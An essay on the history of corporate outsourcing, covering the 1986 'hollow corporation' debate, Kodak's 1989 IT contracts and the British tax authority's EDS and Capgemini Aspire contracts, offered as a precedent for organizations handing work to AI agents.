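# Outsourcing and the hollow corporation as a precedent for handing organizational functions to AI

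## The hollow corporation and the terms of the outsourcing debate

Outsourcing is paying an outside firm to do work that an organization did, or could do, itself. It overlaps with offshoring, which means moving work to another country, either to a supplier or to the firm's own office there. Insourcing means bringing outsourced work back to the firm's own employees. From the 1980s on, large companies outsourced manufacturing and computing, then back-office work such as payroll and accounting, and later parts of design and research. They usually did it to cut costs or gain skills they lacked. Some lost the expertise they needed to supervise their suppliers, and some paid to take the work back.

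An organization that hands over work it used to understand may get the work done better and more cheaply. It may also lose the ability to tell good work from bad, and find this out only when something goes wrong. Managers and economists have argued for forty years over which to expect. The best-known phrase in the debate, "the hollow corporation," came from a magazine.

### BusinessWeek's warning

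On 3 March 1986 the American weekly BusinessWeek published a special report on what its writers called the hollow corporation. The economist John Kay, in Economics Observatory's *The hollow corporation*, credits the idea to Norman Jonas, a journalist at the magazine. Fujiwara's (藤原) 1999 Japanese paper *hollow corporationの多面性* (roughly, "the many sides of the hollow corporation") goes through the report's argument in detail.

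A hollow corporation was a manufacturer that designed, marketed and distributed goods, often at a good profit, but had other firms make most or all of them. General Electric imported $1.4 billion worth of consumer electronics from Asia in 1985 to sell in the United States under its own brand. RCA put its logo on Hitachi's products. Nike's managers thought of their company as a research, development and marketing business, and estimated that a $45 shoe from South Korea would cost $65 or more to make in the United States. The extreme case was Lewis Galoob Toys, which sold $58 million worth of toys a year with 115 employees. Inventors and entertainment companies supplied most of its ideas, and outside specialists did most of the design and engineering. A dozen Hong Kong contractors made and boxed the toys, passing the labour-intensive work on to factories in China.

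BusinessWeek granted that each of these decisions could make perfect sense for the company that took it, but feared that together they would leave the American economy without a production base and with falling living standards. The fear rested on a claim that technical knowledge depends on production. Lester Thurow, an economist at MIT, argued that the largest technical advances come from the learning that continuous production brings, and that university laboratories cannot supply them in isolation. J. D. Kuehler, a senior vice-president of IBM, warned that a firm that keeps buying from outside will lose its understanding of how to use new technology and, in the end, its ability to design. IBM had brought out its personal computer quickly by buying many of the parts, and had then put hundreds of millions of dollars into automated factories to make the important ones itself.

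Suppliers could also turn into rivals. Several American sports brands had bought rackets from Kunnan, a Taiwanese firm that by then sold widely in the United States. Tektronix, an instrument maker, had bought 20-inch colour displays from Seiko, which later sold its own model for 20 percent less than Tektronix charged.

Congress noticed at once: govinfo's *Business Week (magazine)*, an index page for the Congressional Record, lists ten pages of "Hollow Corporations" under 4 March 1986, the day after the cover date, and eleven more under 26 March. A year later, in Business Week's *Can America Compete?* (1987), Jonas repeated the charge that buying components and whole products abroad might maximize short-run profits but could deprive "companies and the country" of "the ability to manufacture and innovate". He also quoted Stephen Cohen, who co-wrote the forthcoming *Manufacturing Matters*: "You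 can't control what you can't produce." Cohen's claim is much stronger than the one about profits, and it is the one worth testing.

### Weidenbaum's reply

Murray Weidenbaum, who directed the Center for the Study of American Business at Washington University in St. Louis, thought the alarm about hollow corporations was mistaken. In *Filling in the Hollowed-Out Corporation*, published in autumn 1989, he pointed to falling production costs, better products and a surge in research and development (R&D) (Weidenbaum, 1989). He followed it in March 1990 with *The Myth of the Hollowed-Out Corporation*, a paper on the future of American manufacturing (Weidenbaum, 1990).

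*The Myth of U.S. Manufacturing* (Weidenbaum, 1989), the newspaper version, is blunter. Weidenbaum wrote that the pessimists had drawn a straight line through two points on the industrial production index, its peak in July 1981 (113) and its low in October 1982 (100). By the end of 1988, production was 24 percent above the 1981 peak. Manufacturing employment never returned to its 1979 high of more than 21 million, but Weidenbaum attributed that to rising productivity. He said manufacturing's share of national output was about the same as it had been three decades earlier.

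BusinessWeek had printed a very different figure, with manufacturing's share of output falling from 30 percent in 1953 to 21 percent in 1985. Both figures can be right, because if the prices of factory goods rise more slowly than other prices, manufacturing's share shrinks in current dollars while holding steady in real terms. This probably explains most of the difference. The Philadelphia Fed's *What can output measures tell us about deindustrialization in the nation* (1989) supports Weidenbaum on the real measure, finding that manufacturing output grew in step with real gross national product. But *Output Growth in Manufacturing*, a chapter from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports the economist Lawrence Mishel's objection that the official output series for 1977 to 1981 showed nearly double the growth implied by data on purchases between industries. If Mishel was right, manufacturing's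 share looked steady partly because of how the official statistics were calculated.

Weidenbaum was still closer to right about the national economy, at least over the following decade. Looking back in 1999, Fujiwara found some of the misery BusinessWeek had predicted, but also a revived manufacturing sector and well-paid, productive services. Fujiwara concluded that the magazine's diagnosis had not been clearly correct.

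None of this settles whether individual firms lost capabilities. A sector's output can grow while some of its companies lose the ability to do particular things, and national statistics will not show that loss. Weidenbaum himself welcomed companies narrowing their range and concentrating on niches. His R&D figures come closest to an answer, since firms that spend more on their own research are presumably not giving up on innovation. But the figures are totals, so they cannot show whether a company that stopped making television sets could still design one.

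### Network firms, virtual firms and their critics

Some management scholars saw the same companies as an improvement. In 1986, Raymond Miles and Charles Snow described the network organization, in which separate firms each take one function, such as design, manufacture or distribution, and a broker assembles them for one product and reassembles them for the next. Miles called the most fluid version a "dynamic network" and, by Fujiwara's account, thought its lack of bureaucracy suited a time when managers and workers wanted more say in their jobs. William Davidow and Michael Malone went further in their 1992 book *The Virtual Corporation*, imagining firms so closely tied to suppliers and customers by information technology that the boundaries of the company would blur.

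In "Strategic Outsourcing" (1994), James Brian Quinn and Frederick Hilmer advised firms to put their own resources into a few core competences, the activities in which they can be among the best and which their customers value. Firms should buy most of the rest, unless depending on a supplier would leave them dangerously exposed. Quinn and Hilmer counted the loss of critical skills among the risks. Their careful case for outsourcing therefore already includes much of the critics' worry, and the dispute is over how well a company can know in advance which skills are critical.

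The optimists had good evidence from the electronics industry of the 1990s. Sturgeon (1997), in *Does Manufacturing Still Matter?*, found that American electronics firms were increasingly outsourcing production while keeping product definition, design and marketing in-house, and that dire predictions of further losses to foreign rivals had proved unfounded. His main example was Apple, which in April 1996 sold its largest American computer factory, in Fountain, Colorado, even though it was struggling to meet demand. The buyer, the contract manufacturer SCI Systems, agreed to keep making Apple computers there for three years, kept most of the 1,100 workers, and could use the same lines for its other customers, including Hewlett-Packard and IBM. Apple no longer had to pay for and run the factory, and it could raise output later without building a new one.

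Under this arrangement, anyone with a good design could hire the same factories, so owning production no longer protected a brand against newcomers. Sturgeon concluded that success would depend more closely on product innovation. Apple succeeded under these conditions. When Kay wrote his piece for the Economics Observatory, the company was worth about $2.75 trillion, with only some $45 billion in property, plant and inventories. Apple is about as hollow as a manufacturer can be in BusinessWeek's sense, but it never outsourced its product design.

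The television makers RCA and Zenith did worse. They moved production to Asia because assembly took little skill and they believed the product was mature. According to Kota and Mahoney (2020), they lost the design and engineering skills they needed to keep up, which helps to explain why American producers missed the market for flat screens. In 1992, "Outsourcing and Industrial Decline", by Richard Bettis, Stephen Bradley and Gary Hamel, had described a general pattern in which each decision to outsource looks sound on its own figures but removes some of the company's skill. That loss makes it harder to justify keeping the next activity, and the company gradually ends up in a position that nobody chose.

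The most useful explanation of why one group of firms prospered and the other declined comes from a 1996 article by Henry Chesbrough and David Teece, subtitled "When Is Virtual Virtuous?". It separates autonomous innovations, which a firm can introduce without redesigning everything around them, from systemic ones, which bring their benefits only if related parts change too. A better turbocharger is autonomous because it fits into an existing car, while instant photography was systemic because it needed a new film and a new camera together. Outsourcing suits autonomous innovations because a specification can contain most of what the supplier needs to know. It suits systemic innovations less well because firms have to exchange knowledge while the design is still changing, and independent firms have reason to hold some of it back.

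This fits both electronics stories fairly well. Sturgeon noted that brand-name firms usually had highly formalized links with their manufacturers. In colour television, Kota and Mahoney describe Japanese producers such as Sony changing the product and the production process together, with solid-state chassis, integrated circuits and automation. A firm that had sent production away was badly placed to follow. But RCA and Zenith thought they were dealing with autonomous innovation, where outsourcing is safe. Telling autonomous innovation from systemic innovation takes knowledge of the technology, and outsourcing puts that knowledge at risk.

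### Transaction costs, agents and contracts

Economics helps explain why handing work to another firm is harder than buying a finished good. The *make-or-buy decision* is the choice between doing work inside the firm and paying someone else for it. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that the choice depends on *transaction costs*, the costs of using the market: finding a supplier, agreeing on terms, checking the work and enforcing the deal. Oliver Williamson later showed why these costs rise when one side must invest in something that has little use elsewhere. A bakery can buy flour from any supplier, but if a supplier builds a mill to suit one bakery's recipe and the bakery comes to rely on it, neither can easily replace the other.

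The *principal-agent problem* is the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when you cannot fully see what they do or know. A driver who knows nothing about engines cannot tell whether the mechanic's repair was necessary. Outsourcing can make this worse over time, because a client that stops doing the work may also lose the knowledge it needs to check the supplier.

An *incomplete contract* does not settle what the parties must do in every situation that may arise, and in practice every long-term contract is incomplete. A ten-year computing contract signed in 1990, for example, would have had no price for running a website. When an unforeseen need arises, the two sides have to bargain, and the client bargains badly if it cannot do the work itself and no longer knows what the work should cost.

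### Absorptive capacity

The fourth idea comes from *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990), which gave that name to a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. Cohen and Levinthal argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Their evidence begins with individual learners. Students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Likewise, a company whose engineers have run a production line can recognize the value of a new way to automate one.

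Firms acquire this ability mostly as a by-product of their own R&D and manufacturing. Their accounts do not record it, so a company that decides whether to outsource by comparing a supplier's quote with its own production cost leaves out what its staff learn by doing the work.

According to Cohen and Levinthal, the company could buy the knowledge back later only to a limited extent, whether by hiring people, engaging consultants or acquiring another firm. Much of what a technical staff needs to know concerns the firm's own routines, needs and contacts, and people learn that only by working there. Keeping one expert to watch the field and report back is not enough either, because the colleagues who receive the reports need enough background to understand them, and in a specialized field they may need a lot.

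Their most striking claim is that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again take in and use new knowledge there, however valuable that knowledge becomes. They called this "lockout." Without current expertise, the firm doesn't recognize early signs that a technology is becoming important, so it never corrects its low opinion of the field. Learning also builds on earlier learning, so catching up costs more each year, and even a firm that sees its mistake may decide that fixing it is not worth the expense. On this account, managers who report no ill effects from outsourcing may be right, but they may also lack the expertise to notice them.

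Cohen and Levinthal limit their claim about lockout to quickly moving fields, so it gives little reason to keep the cleaning or the canteen in-house. They also note that a firm's own R&D contributes less to its absorptive capacity as outside knowledge becomes easier to learn, and would contribute nothing if the firm could use that knowledge without any expertise. They tested the wider theory on data about R&D spending, and other researchers have since tested it statistically many times.

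### Why compare outsourcing with AI

Organizations are now handing work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Earlier managers sent much of the same work to suppliers, such as customer service, programming and document review. In both cases, employees stop doing the work, and someone has to judge the quality of results produced elsewhere. The long-run effects of using AI agents will take years to appear, whereas outsourcing already has a record of contracts, failures and reversals spanning decades.

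Outsourcing is an imperfect precedent for relying on AI, and the 1986 debate already hinted at why. BusinessWeek hoped that computer-integrated manufacturing, the nearly automatic factory, would let American companies make things at home again. Fujiwara pointed out that the magazine had overlooked a risk. A factory that needs hardly any workers could produce a "semi-hollow corporation", which would keep production inside the company but lose most of the people who knew how to do it. In some ways, a firm that relies on AI is closer to that position than to the position of a firm that contracts work out to a supplier.

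Three questions make the outsourcing cases useful as precedents for handing functions to AI. The first is whether the organization handed over a routine task, a whole function, or the judgment about what to do. The second is what knowledge it kept, and whether the people who had that knowledge still did the work or only managed the contract. The third is how much money, time and hiring it took to reverse the decision or, if nobody tried, whether anyone still could.

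## Kodak's 1989 contracts and the spread of total IT outsourcing

On 25 July 1989 Eastman Kodak, the photographic company based in Rochester, New York, announced that IBM would build, own and run a new data centre, staffed by IBM employees, to replace four of Kodak's own. According to UPI (1989), IBM would offer jobs to about 275 Kodak staff. A Kodak spokesman said analysts expected savings of up to 40 or 50 percent, some of which IBM might keep. The day before, Kodak had announced a $225 million charge to pay for job cuts and restructuring.

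The proposal came from IBM, which wanted to depend less on selling machines, the Los Angeles Times reported in *IBM to Manage Kodak Data System*. Katherine Hudson, who directed Kodak's corporate information systems, signed up two other suppliers. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, took over the voice and data network, and Businessland, a computer dealer, took over buying and supporting personal computers.

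Kodak became the best-known model for *total outsourcing*, which means handing all or nearly all of a function, usually 80 percent or more of its budget, to suppliers. Yet Kodak kept systems development, the work of designing and writing new software for its own business, which is the part of IT that depends most on knowing the business. McFarlan and Nolan (1995) explain in *How to Manage an IT Outsourcing Alliance* that people who need a new system find out what they want by trial and error, and Kodak worried about managing that back-and-forth across two companies.

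Kodak and IBM did not publish their terms, and later figures vary widely. The Los Angeles Times' *Getting Help From Outside* (1991) put the three deals at $500 million over three years, while the Rochester Business Journal's *Outsourcers eye chance to win Kodak IT contract* (2003) put them at $250 million over ten years.

### What happened to the three contracts

IBM's contract was still running in 2003, when Kodak was seeking bids for the work from 2005 onward. McFarlan and Nolan report that chief information officers who disliked outsourcing used to point out, with some relief, that only one of Kodak's three contracts had been free of problems. However, that contract was by far the largest of the three.

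Relations with Digital were rougher. In April 1993 a Digital vice-president wrote to a Kodak executive about smoothing out the "relationship spikes" between the companies (Gullotti, 1993). The letter concerned their dealings in general, but the network contract changed that December, when Digital passed the voice network to Northern Telecom, a maker of telephone equipment. Northern Telecom paid $15.9 million for the assets and hired 68 Digital employees, all of whom had once worked for Kodak and were now joining their third employer in about four years. Digital also dropped its obligations to keep a pool of money for new equipment and to give Kodak extra technical help at no charge. Tech Monitor reported that by about 1995 Digital had lost the rest of the network to IBM's services subsidiary.

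Businessland, the third supplier, is probably the one that McFarlan and Nolan say went through several reorganizations after financial distress. Kodak dealt with these troubles by renegotiating or moving work to another supplier, and there is no sign that it returned the network to its own staff.

### Why Kodak's example carried weight

Large computing contracts date back to at least 1963, when Electronic Data Systems (EDS) was processing data for Frito-Lay. But McFarlan and Nolan write that before Kodak, managers mostly thought outsourcing was for small and medium-sized companies with badly run computer departments. Researchers at Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), a rival supplier, called Kodak the first major American corporation to outsource its information systems without being in serious financial distress.

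The distinction matters because outsiders can learn different things from each kind of deal. First City, a Texas bank, badly needed capital when it gave EDS a $550 million account. EDS bought the bank's computing assets and $20 million of its preferred stock. Executives at other companies could learn from this that First City needed cash, but not much about whether EDS ran computers well. Kodak had had a disappointing quarter, but it could have kept running its own data centres, so its decision looked like a judgment about the service. The decision also made it harder for computing managers to dismiss outsourcing as a last resort, and McFarlan and Nolan saw how hostile some of those managers were when Hudson explained her reasons at conferences.

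Moore (2005), in *Can Outsourcing Save Jobs?*, recalls that people once called the practice "doing the Kodak". But two statistical studies differ on whether other firms outsourced because Kodak had done so.

### The dispute over the Kodak effect

Both studies used *diffusion models*, which are formulas for how many firms adopt a practice in each period. Suppose 100 firms might outsource their computing. If salespeople and the trade press persuade a tenth of the holdouts every year, ten firms sign in the first year, nine in the second and about eight in the third. Adoption is fastest at the start. This is called *external influence* because the persuasion comes from outside the group of adopters.

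If firms copy one another instead, the number of newcomers depends on how many have already signed. With a moderate tendency to copy, one firm might join in a year when only two have signed, and a dozen in a year when fifty have. The numbers fall again once few holdouts remain. This is *internal influence*, and it produces an S-shaped curve. A mixed model contains both:

new adopters = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

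Here M is the number of firms that might adopt, N is the number that already have, p measures the outside push, and q measures imitation. The examples above use p = 0.1 with no imitation, then q = 0.5 with no outside push. Researchers look for the version that best reproduces the actual contract dates.

Loh and Venkatraman (1992), in *Diffusion of Information Technology Outsourcing*, searched publications electronically for American contracts and found that firms had imitated one another after Kodak's decision. They called this the Kodak effect. Hu, Saunders and Gebelt (1997), in *Diffusion of Information Systems Outsourcing*, tested four models on 175 firms that outsourced between January 1985 and January 1995. They found no evidence of a Kodak effect, and the mixed models fitted best.

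This could have happened in several ways. Loh and Venkatraman had at most about three years of contracts after Kodak's, and the early part of an S-curve is hard to distinguish from other kinds of growth. Their search could also find only deals that someone had written about. If journalists took more interest in outsourcing after Kodak, the count would have jumped even if the number of deals had not. IBM and Digital were also sending large sales forces into the market at about the same time, which could have caused an acceleration after 1989.

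The two results are also closer than they sound. Hu, Saunders and Gebelt found that firms responded both to one another and to outside pressure, so their mixed model includes imitation, but they rejected the idea that Kodak marked a turning point. Mann, Kauffman and colleagues (2011), in *Are There Contagion Effects in IT and Business Process Outsourcing?*, later found signs of contagion too, and argued that very large deals can set it off. But they were mainly interested in contracts worth more than $1 billion, and Kodak's were much smaller by any published figure. Imitation probably helped outsourcing spread, but the case that Kodak started it rests more on what managers said at the time than on the adoption curves.

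### Why firms joined in

Lacity and Hirschheim (1993), in *The Information Systems Outsourcing Bandwagon*, interviewed executives, computing staff, suppliers and consultants about outsourcing decisions at fourteen large American companies. Five had decided against outsourcing. Of the nine that went ahead, two had such bad service that they ended their contracts early, built new data centres and hired new computing departments. The companies were not a random sample, so these proportions are weak evidence about outsourcing in general, but the interviews are good evidence of how managers reasoned.

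Many executives had come to see computing as a utility. Kodak's Henry Pfendt said the decision came down to whether a company wanted to "manage commodities", and a manager at Southland compared outsourcing to buying electricity. On this view, a large specialist should always be cheaper. The trade press reported savings of 10 to 50 percent, which seemed to support this view, but Lacity and Hirschheim point out that these figures were usually forecasts made when the contract was signed, and that companies rarely publicize their failures.

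Some firms, like First City, wanted cash. Others wanted an outsider to push through changes that their own managers could not. At one petroleum company, the operating divisions refused to merge their six data centres until senior management threatened them with outsourcing. The divisions then agreed, and the company saved $22 million without hiring a supplier. Lacity and Hirschheim take such cases as evidence that a company can often make the same savings itself. McFarlan and Nolan are more sympathetic to outsourcing, partly because they had seen a company that could not make these savings in practice, since its computing department lacked the power to merge the data centres.

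Kodak's example also encouraged short contracts. Vaughn Hovey, its director of data centre services, described the suppliers as partners and said that Kodak rarely referred to its "six- or seven-page contract". Lacity and Hirschheim thought this was risky to copy. Kodak's suppliers had good reason to treat it well because it received so much press coverage, which a less famous customer could not expect. An IBM vice-president had said on the first day that he expected the partnership to become a showcase.

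### Inside a ten-year contract

By the mid-1990s contracts normally ran for ten years, and the sums had grown. The energy company Enron signed a ten-year contract with EDS for $750 million. The defence manufacturer General Dynamics received $200 million for its computing assets when it outsourced to CSC. Xerox also outsourced to EDS, and in 2001 the two companies extended their contract to 2009 at a value of $1.5 billion. *The Value of Selective IT Sourcing* gives industry estimates of $4 billion a year for the whole outsourcing market in 1989 and nearly $40 billion a few years later. Other estimates differ by a factor of two or more, depending on what the analysts counted.

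At the start of a typical contract, the supplier bought the client's computers, took over its leases and software licences, and hired much of its computing staff. The same people therefore often kept doing the client's work. Managers at one industrial equipment manufacturer outsourced because they thought their staff lacked the skills to install a new computer architecture. The supplier hired those staff and gave them the job, and the installation failed. Suppliers could also move the best people to other clients. An executive at a diversified services company told Lacity and Hirschheim that he had lost his three best managers this way.

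The supplier then charged a fixed fee for a *baseline*, the bundle of services that the client had been using before the contract, and charged extra for anything beyond it. Many clients had never measured what they used. Their analysts had helped colleagues set up printers or check spreadsheets without recording it, so this work fell outside the baseline. One petroleum company received a bill for almost $500,000 in extra fees in the first month, for services that its managers thought they had already bought. Even a well-measured baseline could lead to extra fees, because a client whose baseline was set at its average monthly use would exceed it in about half of all months.

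The revised agreement of December 1993 between Digital and Kodak had the same structure. Kodak would pay $962,000 a month for a defined set of services, even if it used less than the two companies had forecast, and would pay extra if it used more. Digital's lawyers summarized the agreement in a memo kept with Gullotti's letters.

Falling costs were the supplier's largest advantage over a ten-year contract. Lacity and Hirschheim put the fall in the unit cost of computing at 20 to 30 percent a year. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on computing, and a supplier offers to do the same work for $90 million a year for ten years. The supplier loses $10 million in the first year. If its costs then fall by 20 percent a year, it spends $64 million in the third year and about $13 million in the tenth. Over the whole contract it collects $900 million and spends about $446 million. The client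 gets the promised 10 percent saving, but only relative to its original $100 million a year, which is far more than the same work would cost by the end of the contract.

Real contracts were less one-sided than this, because wages did not fall with the price of hardware. Suppliers also paid large sums upfront for the client's assets and the changeover, and needed years to earn that money back. McFarlan and Nolan gave this as one reason for the ten-year term, and advised clients to ask for clauses that lowered the price as hardware became cheaper.

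The two pairs of researchers disagreed about how a client should protect itself. Lacity and Hirschheim wanted a tight contract with detailed measures and penalties, because a supplier that earns more when its client's bill rises is not a partner. McFarlan and Nolan thought that no contract could provide for ten years of changing technology, and advised clients to put more effort into managing the relationship. Both approaches depend on the client keeping people who understand the work.

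Some early customers had let those people go. *Outsourcing Information Systems Services* (Eggleton and Otter, 1991) describes the French arm of an oil company that contracted out nearly all its computing. Within a few years it had old, expensive systems in an aggressive market, and it had to rebuild its own team of systems analysts, although suppliers continued to run the machines. Bunzl, a British manufacturing and distribution group, transferred all its central systems staff. Its costs fell but new development slowed, and it then cut back its outsourcing considerably. Canada Post avoided this problem by keeping a strong group of business analysts from the start.

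### Payroll, personnel and accounting

Companies were outsourcing office work by the 1960s, when computer bureaus ran payrolls and general ledgers, mostly for small and medium-sized firms. ADP, which began as a punch-card payroll company in 1949, had grown into a $3 billion business by the mid-1990s. Larger companies followed around the time of the Kodak deal. IBM handed its mailroom to Pitney Bowes in 1989, according to Westfair Online, and Hyatt Hotels had contracted out its payroll by 1991.

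At first these were mostly single tasks. The computing contracts of the 1990s offered a model for handing over most of a department under one long agreement, and in 1999 the oil company BP applied it to personnel, signing a contract with Exult, a young firm that specialized in personnel work for large companies. Payroll suits a fixed baseline fairly well because payslips are easy to count. Personnel departments also advise managers on hiring, discipline and pay, which is much closer to the unrecorded help that had caused so many arguments in computing. Lacity and Hirschheim had already asked how a contract could measure advice or courtesy, and their best answer was to log it for six months before signing.

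## The British tax authority and the problem of supervising an IT supplier

Unlike Kodak and its suppliers, the British tax authority could not keep the terms of its computing contracts private, because the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, repeatedly examined the contracts. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee then questioned the officials who ran them. Their findings cover two decades, two main suppliers and an attempt to bring much of the work back in-house.

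### From EDS to Capgemini

In 1994 the Inland Revenue, which collected income tax, contracted out its computing and about 2,000 IT staff to EDS, according to Collins's *Capgemini and Fujitsu pocket “incredible” £1.2bn profits from HMRC* (2014). The ten-year contract was initially worth £1 billion, before any inflation or growth. The Revenue spent £2.5 billion, mostly because it asked for more work, according to the National Audit Office's *ASPIRE* (2006). EDS's profit margins ranged from 13.5 to 26.5 percent.

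EDS built the system for paying new tax credits, which top up the incomes of families and low-paid workers. When the system launched in April 2003, it worked so badly that many families received their money late. EDS lost the next contract, but perhaps not because of this failure. The Revenue had started planning that contract in January 2001 and already had three bids by March 2003. EDS, bidding with the consultancy Accenture, reached the final two and offered a slightly lower price than the winner, the French IT company Capgemini (£2.80 billion against £2.83 billion). According to the auditors, Capgemini won because its bid better suited the Revenue's plans for changing how it worked.

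The Revenue had worried that nobody would bid against a supplier as well established as EDS, so it paid part of the bidders' costs and the winner's costs of taking over. The whole exercise cost £75 million, about 2 percent of the projected value of the new contract. The changeover took six months and caused no major disruption, partly because about 96 percent of EDS's staff on the account moved to Capgemini. Many of the people who ran Kodak's voice network had similarly kept doing the same work for a new employer.

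A smaller system, which recorded National Insurance contributions, was harder to transfer. Accenture ran it, the Revenue knew little about the technology inside it, and Accenture's staff were less willing to change employer. The Revenue paid £14 million just to keep using the system. Capgemini and its partner Fujitsu then had trouble moving it to new machines, and Capgemini had to retain Accenture as a subcontractor. The Revenue could evidently change suppliers fairly easily when the people who understood its systems moved to the new supplier, but that is little evidence of how it would have managed without them.

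### What the new contract cost

The new contract, called Aspire, began in July 2004. The following year the Revenue merged with HM Customs and Excise to form HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which later added Customs' outsourced computing to Aspire.

The first year of the Aspire contract cost £539 million, against a forecast of £384 million. The Register reported in *Christmas comes early for IT supplier* (2006) that by December 2006 MPs were hearing that the total could reach £8.5 billion instead of £3.5 billion. HMRC therefore had plenty of warning before the National Audit Office estimated, in *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014), that HMRC would have spent £10.4 billion by 2017, compared with an equivalent figure of £4.1 billion when it chose Capgemini.

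Most of the extra £6.3 billion went on additional work. A three-year extension accounted for £2.3 billion, the merger with Customs for £1 billion, and new projects and services for £3 billion. Higher-than-expected supplier profits explain much less of the increase. According to Campaign4Change's *Aspire* (2016), the suppliers earned £1.2 billion on the £7.9 billion that HMRC had paid by March 2014, a margin of 15.8 percent where HMRC had modelled 12.3 percent. The difference in margin is worth about £280 million.

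HMRC also got a reliable service. The working time each employee lost to computer failures fell from 2,736 minutes in 2007–08 to 387 minutes in 2013–14, and HMRC's operating costs fell by 30 percent over roughly the same period. The auditors' main complaint was that HMRC had done too little to find out whether it was paying a fair price. It never put a significant part of the contract out to competition after 2004, even though its own price comparisons showed that it was paying above market rates. Margaret Hodge, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, said HMRC had committed £5 billion of spending without checking other providers (Hodge, 2014, in *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract*).

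HMRC had also given up some of its means of control in exchange for immediate savings, which it needed to meet its budget. In 2007 it gave up the right to withdraw services from the contract. In 2009 it gave its suppliers exclusivity, suspended until 2011 its right to compare their prices with the market, and relaxed the rules that would have given it a share of high profits.

### The retained organization

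After outsourcing, an organization keeps some staff to set direction, buy well and check the supplier. These staff are called its *retained organization*. The best-known account of the skills they need is in *Core IS Capabilities for Exploiting Information Technology* (Feeny and Willcocks, 1998). Feeny and Willcocks drew on interviews with heads of IT in 61 organizations and on studies of companies that had outsourced. They concluded that managers should ask which IT skills a company needs to keep, whoever does the rest, instead of debating whether IT as a whole was central to their business. They identified nine such skills.

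| Capability | What it involves | What tends to go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Tying IT to the organization's aims and organizing the staff to pursue them | Nobody senior defends the skills the organization will need later |
| Business systems thinking | Seeing how technology could change the way the organization works | New systems automate old, inefficient processes |
| Relationship building | Helping technical staff and users understand each other | Users don't know what to ask for and don't trust what they get |
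| Architecture planning | Designing the overall technical platform | The supplier decides how everything fits together, in its own interest |
| Making technology work | Fixing urgent problems and finding workarounds | Faults persist because each supplier blames another |
| Informed buying | Studying the market, choosing suppliers and negotiating | The organization buys the wrong service or pays too much |
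| Contract facilitation | Giving users one place to resolve problems with a service | Users strike their own deals with suppliers and run up costs |
| Contract monitoring | Holding suppliers to the contract and to market standards | Service or value slips and nobody objects |
| Vendor development | Finding ways for the supplier to add more value | The supplier delivers the contract to the letter and nothing more |

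The argument about architecture planning is the most important one for this case. Companies that had outsourced most of their IT commonly assumed that their suppliers should do this planning too. Feeny and Willcocks objected that a client without its own experts can't tell whether a different platform would do the same job for less. The supplier may know, but has little reason to suggest a change that would reduce its revenue. Feeny and Willcocks described a car manufacturer that had outsourced most of its IT for years but invested heavily in its own planners, so it could negotiate technical changes from a strong position.

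Feeny and Willcocks imagined a small group of very able people providing the nine capabilities, with some covering more than one role. But they found that companies that outsourced in a hurry underestimated the work. At one defence company that had planned its deal more carefully, a single business unit had sixteen people working on contracts, including six who only monitored them.

In *Implementing Core IS Capabilities* (2006), Willcocks, Feeny and Olson followed three organizations that tried to apply the framework between 2000 and 2005. One was a medium-sized organization just beginning to outsource. The others, a multinational and a bank, were several years into large contracts. All three cases suggested that organizations need to keep enough architecture planning and enough people who can do technical work themselves. The researchers also stressed succession planning for leaders, so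 that a capability would not be lost when one person left. Three cases are not a strong test of the framework, especially when some of the researchers had devised it. The HMRC audits are useful because the auditors were not trying to prove the framework right.

### What HMRC was missing

In 2006 the National Audit Office listed lessons from the EDS contract. One was that the department needed its own IT staff to act as an "intelligent customer", able to check a supplier's proposals. The auditors marked this lesson as "fully applied", while noting that HMRC planned to reduce its own staff from 30 to 20 percent of the combined IT team. In 2014 the office found that HMRC had relied too heavily on its suppliers' technical capability from 2004 to 2012, a period that includes the year of the favourable verdict. Either the auditors missed the problem in 2006 or much of it developed later, and in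 both cases good service would have made it easy to overlook.

The auditors' findings closely match some of the nine capabilities, although the auditors did not use these as a checklist. Architecture planning was the clearest gap. Only after 2012 did HMRC begin taking back responsibility for the overall design of its systems and how the parts worked together. Mark Dearnley, its chief digital and information officer, told MPs that this mattered because design "drives the cost base" (Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence*, 2014).

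Informed buying was weak too, as the lack of competition and the lost bargaining rights show. Turnover weakened leadership. Of the fifteen officials who had worked on buying Aspire, only one was still in post soon after the award, and the senior official responsible had also left. HMRC later recruited a new director general from the private sector. On vendor development, the National Audit Office described the systems as stable but expensive in *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016), and said the contract had contributed to HMRC's technology becoming out of date.

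HMRC did better on the day-to-day relationship. Its managers cooperated closely with Capgemini's, though the auditors thought the two sides may have become too accommodating. There is also little sign that HMRC lacked business systems thinking, since it moved tax returns online and automated much of its processing.

Hands-on technical skill is harder to assess. Dearnley told MPs that about 300 civil servants still ran systems that brought in 34 percent of all tax, and did "proper coding". But they worked mostly on former Customs systems, which were outside Aspire. Of the roughly 1,500 people in his department, 95 worked on Aspire, alongside about 4,000 supplier staff. An organization can employ hundreds of programmers and still have too few who understand the systems its supplier runs.

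### Checking the service and judging the work

At its simplest, *contract monitoring* means checking a supplier's performance against the contract. If a contract promises that a computer system will be available 99.9 percent of the time and the monthly report shows 99.5 percent, a contract manager can claim a penalty without knowing how the system works. Feeny and Willcocks still thought the job needed people with substantial IT experience, because a good monitor also compares suppliers with the rest of the market.

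The Aspire contract had more than 500 performance measures, and the supplier could face financial penalties for missing any of about 200 of them. In the first year HMRC received £2.67 million in penalties for eight system failures, about 0.5% of that year's bill, which was £155 million over the forecast. HMRC could use the measures to check whether its systems were running, but the large sums depended on what it had ordered and what each piece of work should cost.

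Prices are harder to check than service levels. Campaign4Change reported that a server typically cost £30,000 a year to run under Aspire, compared with £6,000 in-house or as little as £4,000 on the open market. HMRC had about 4,000 servers, so if the first two figures were typical, it was paying about £120 million a year for work it could have done itself for £24 million. But a server that handles tax returns on deadline day may need security and spare capacity that a cheaper one lacks. Someone who understands the system has to decide how much of the difference is justified, because otherwise the supplier can explain away almost any unfavourable comparison.

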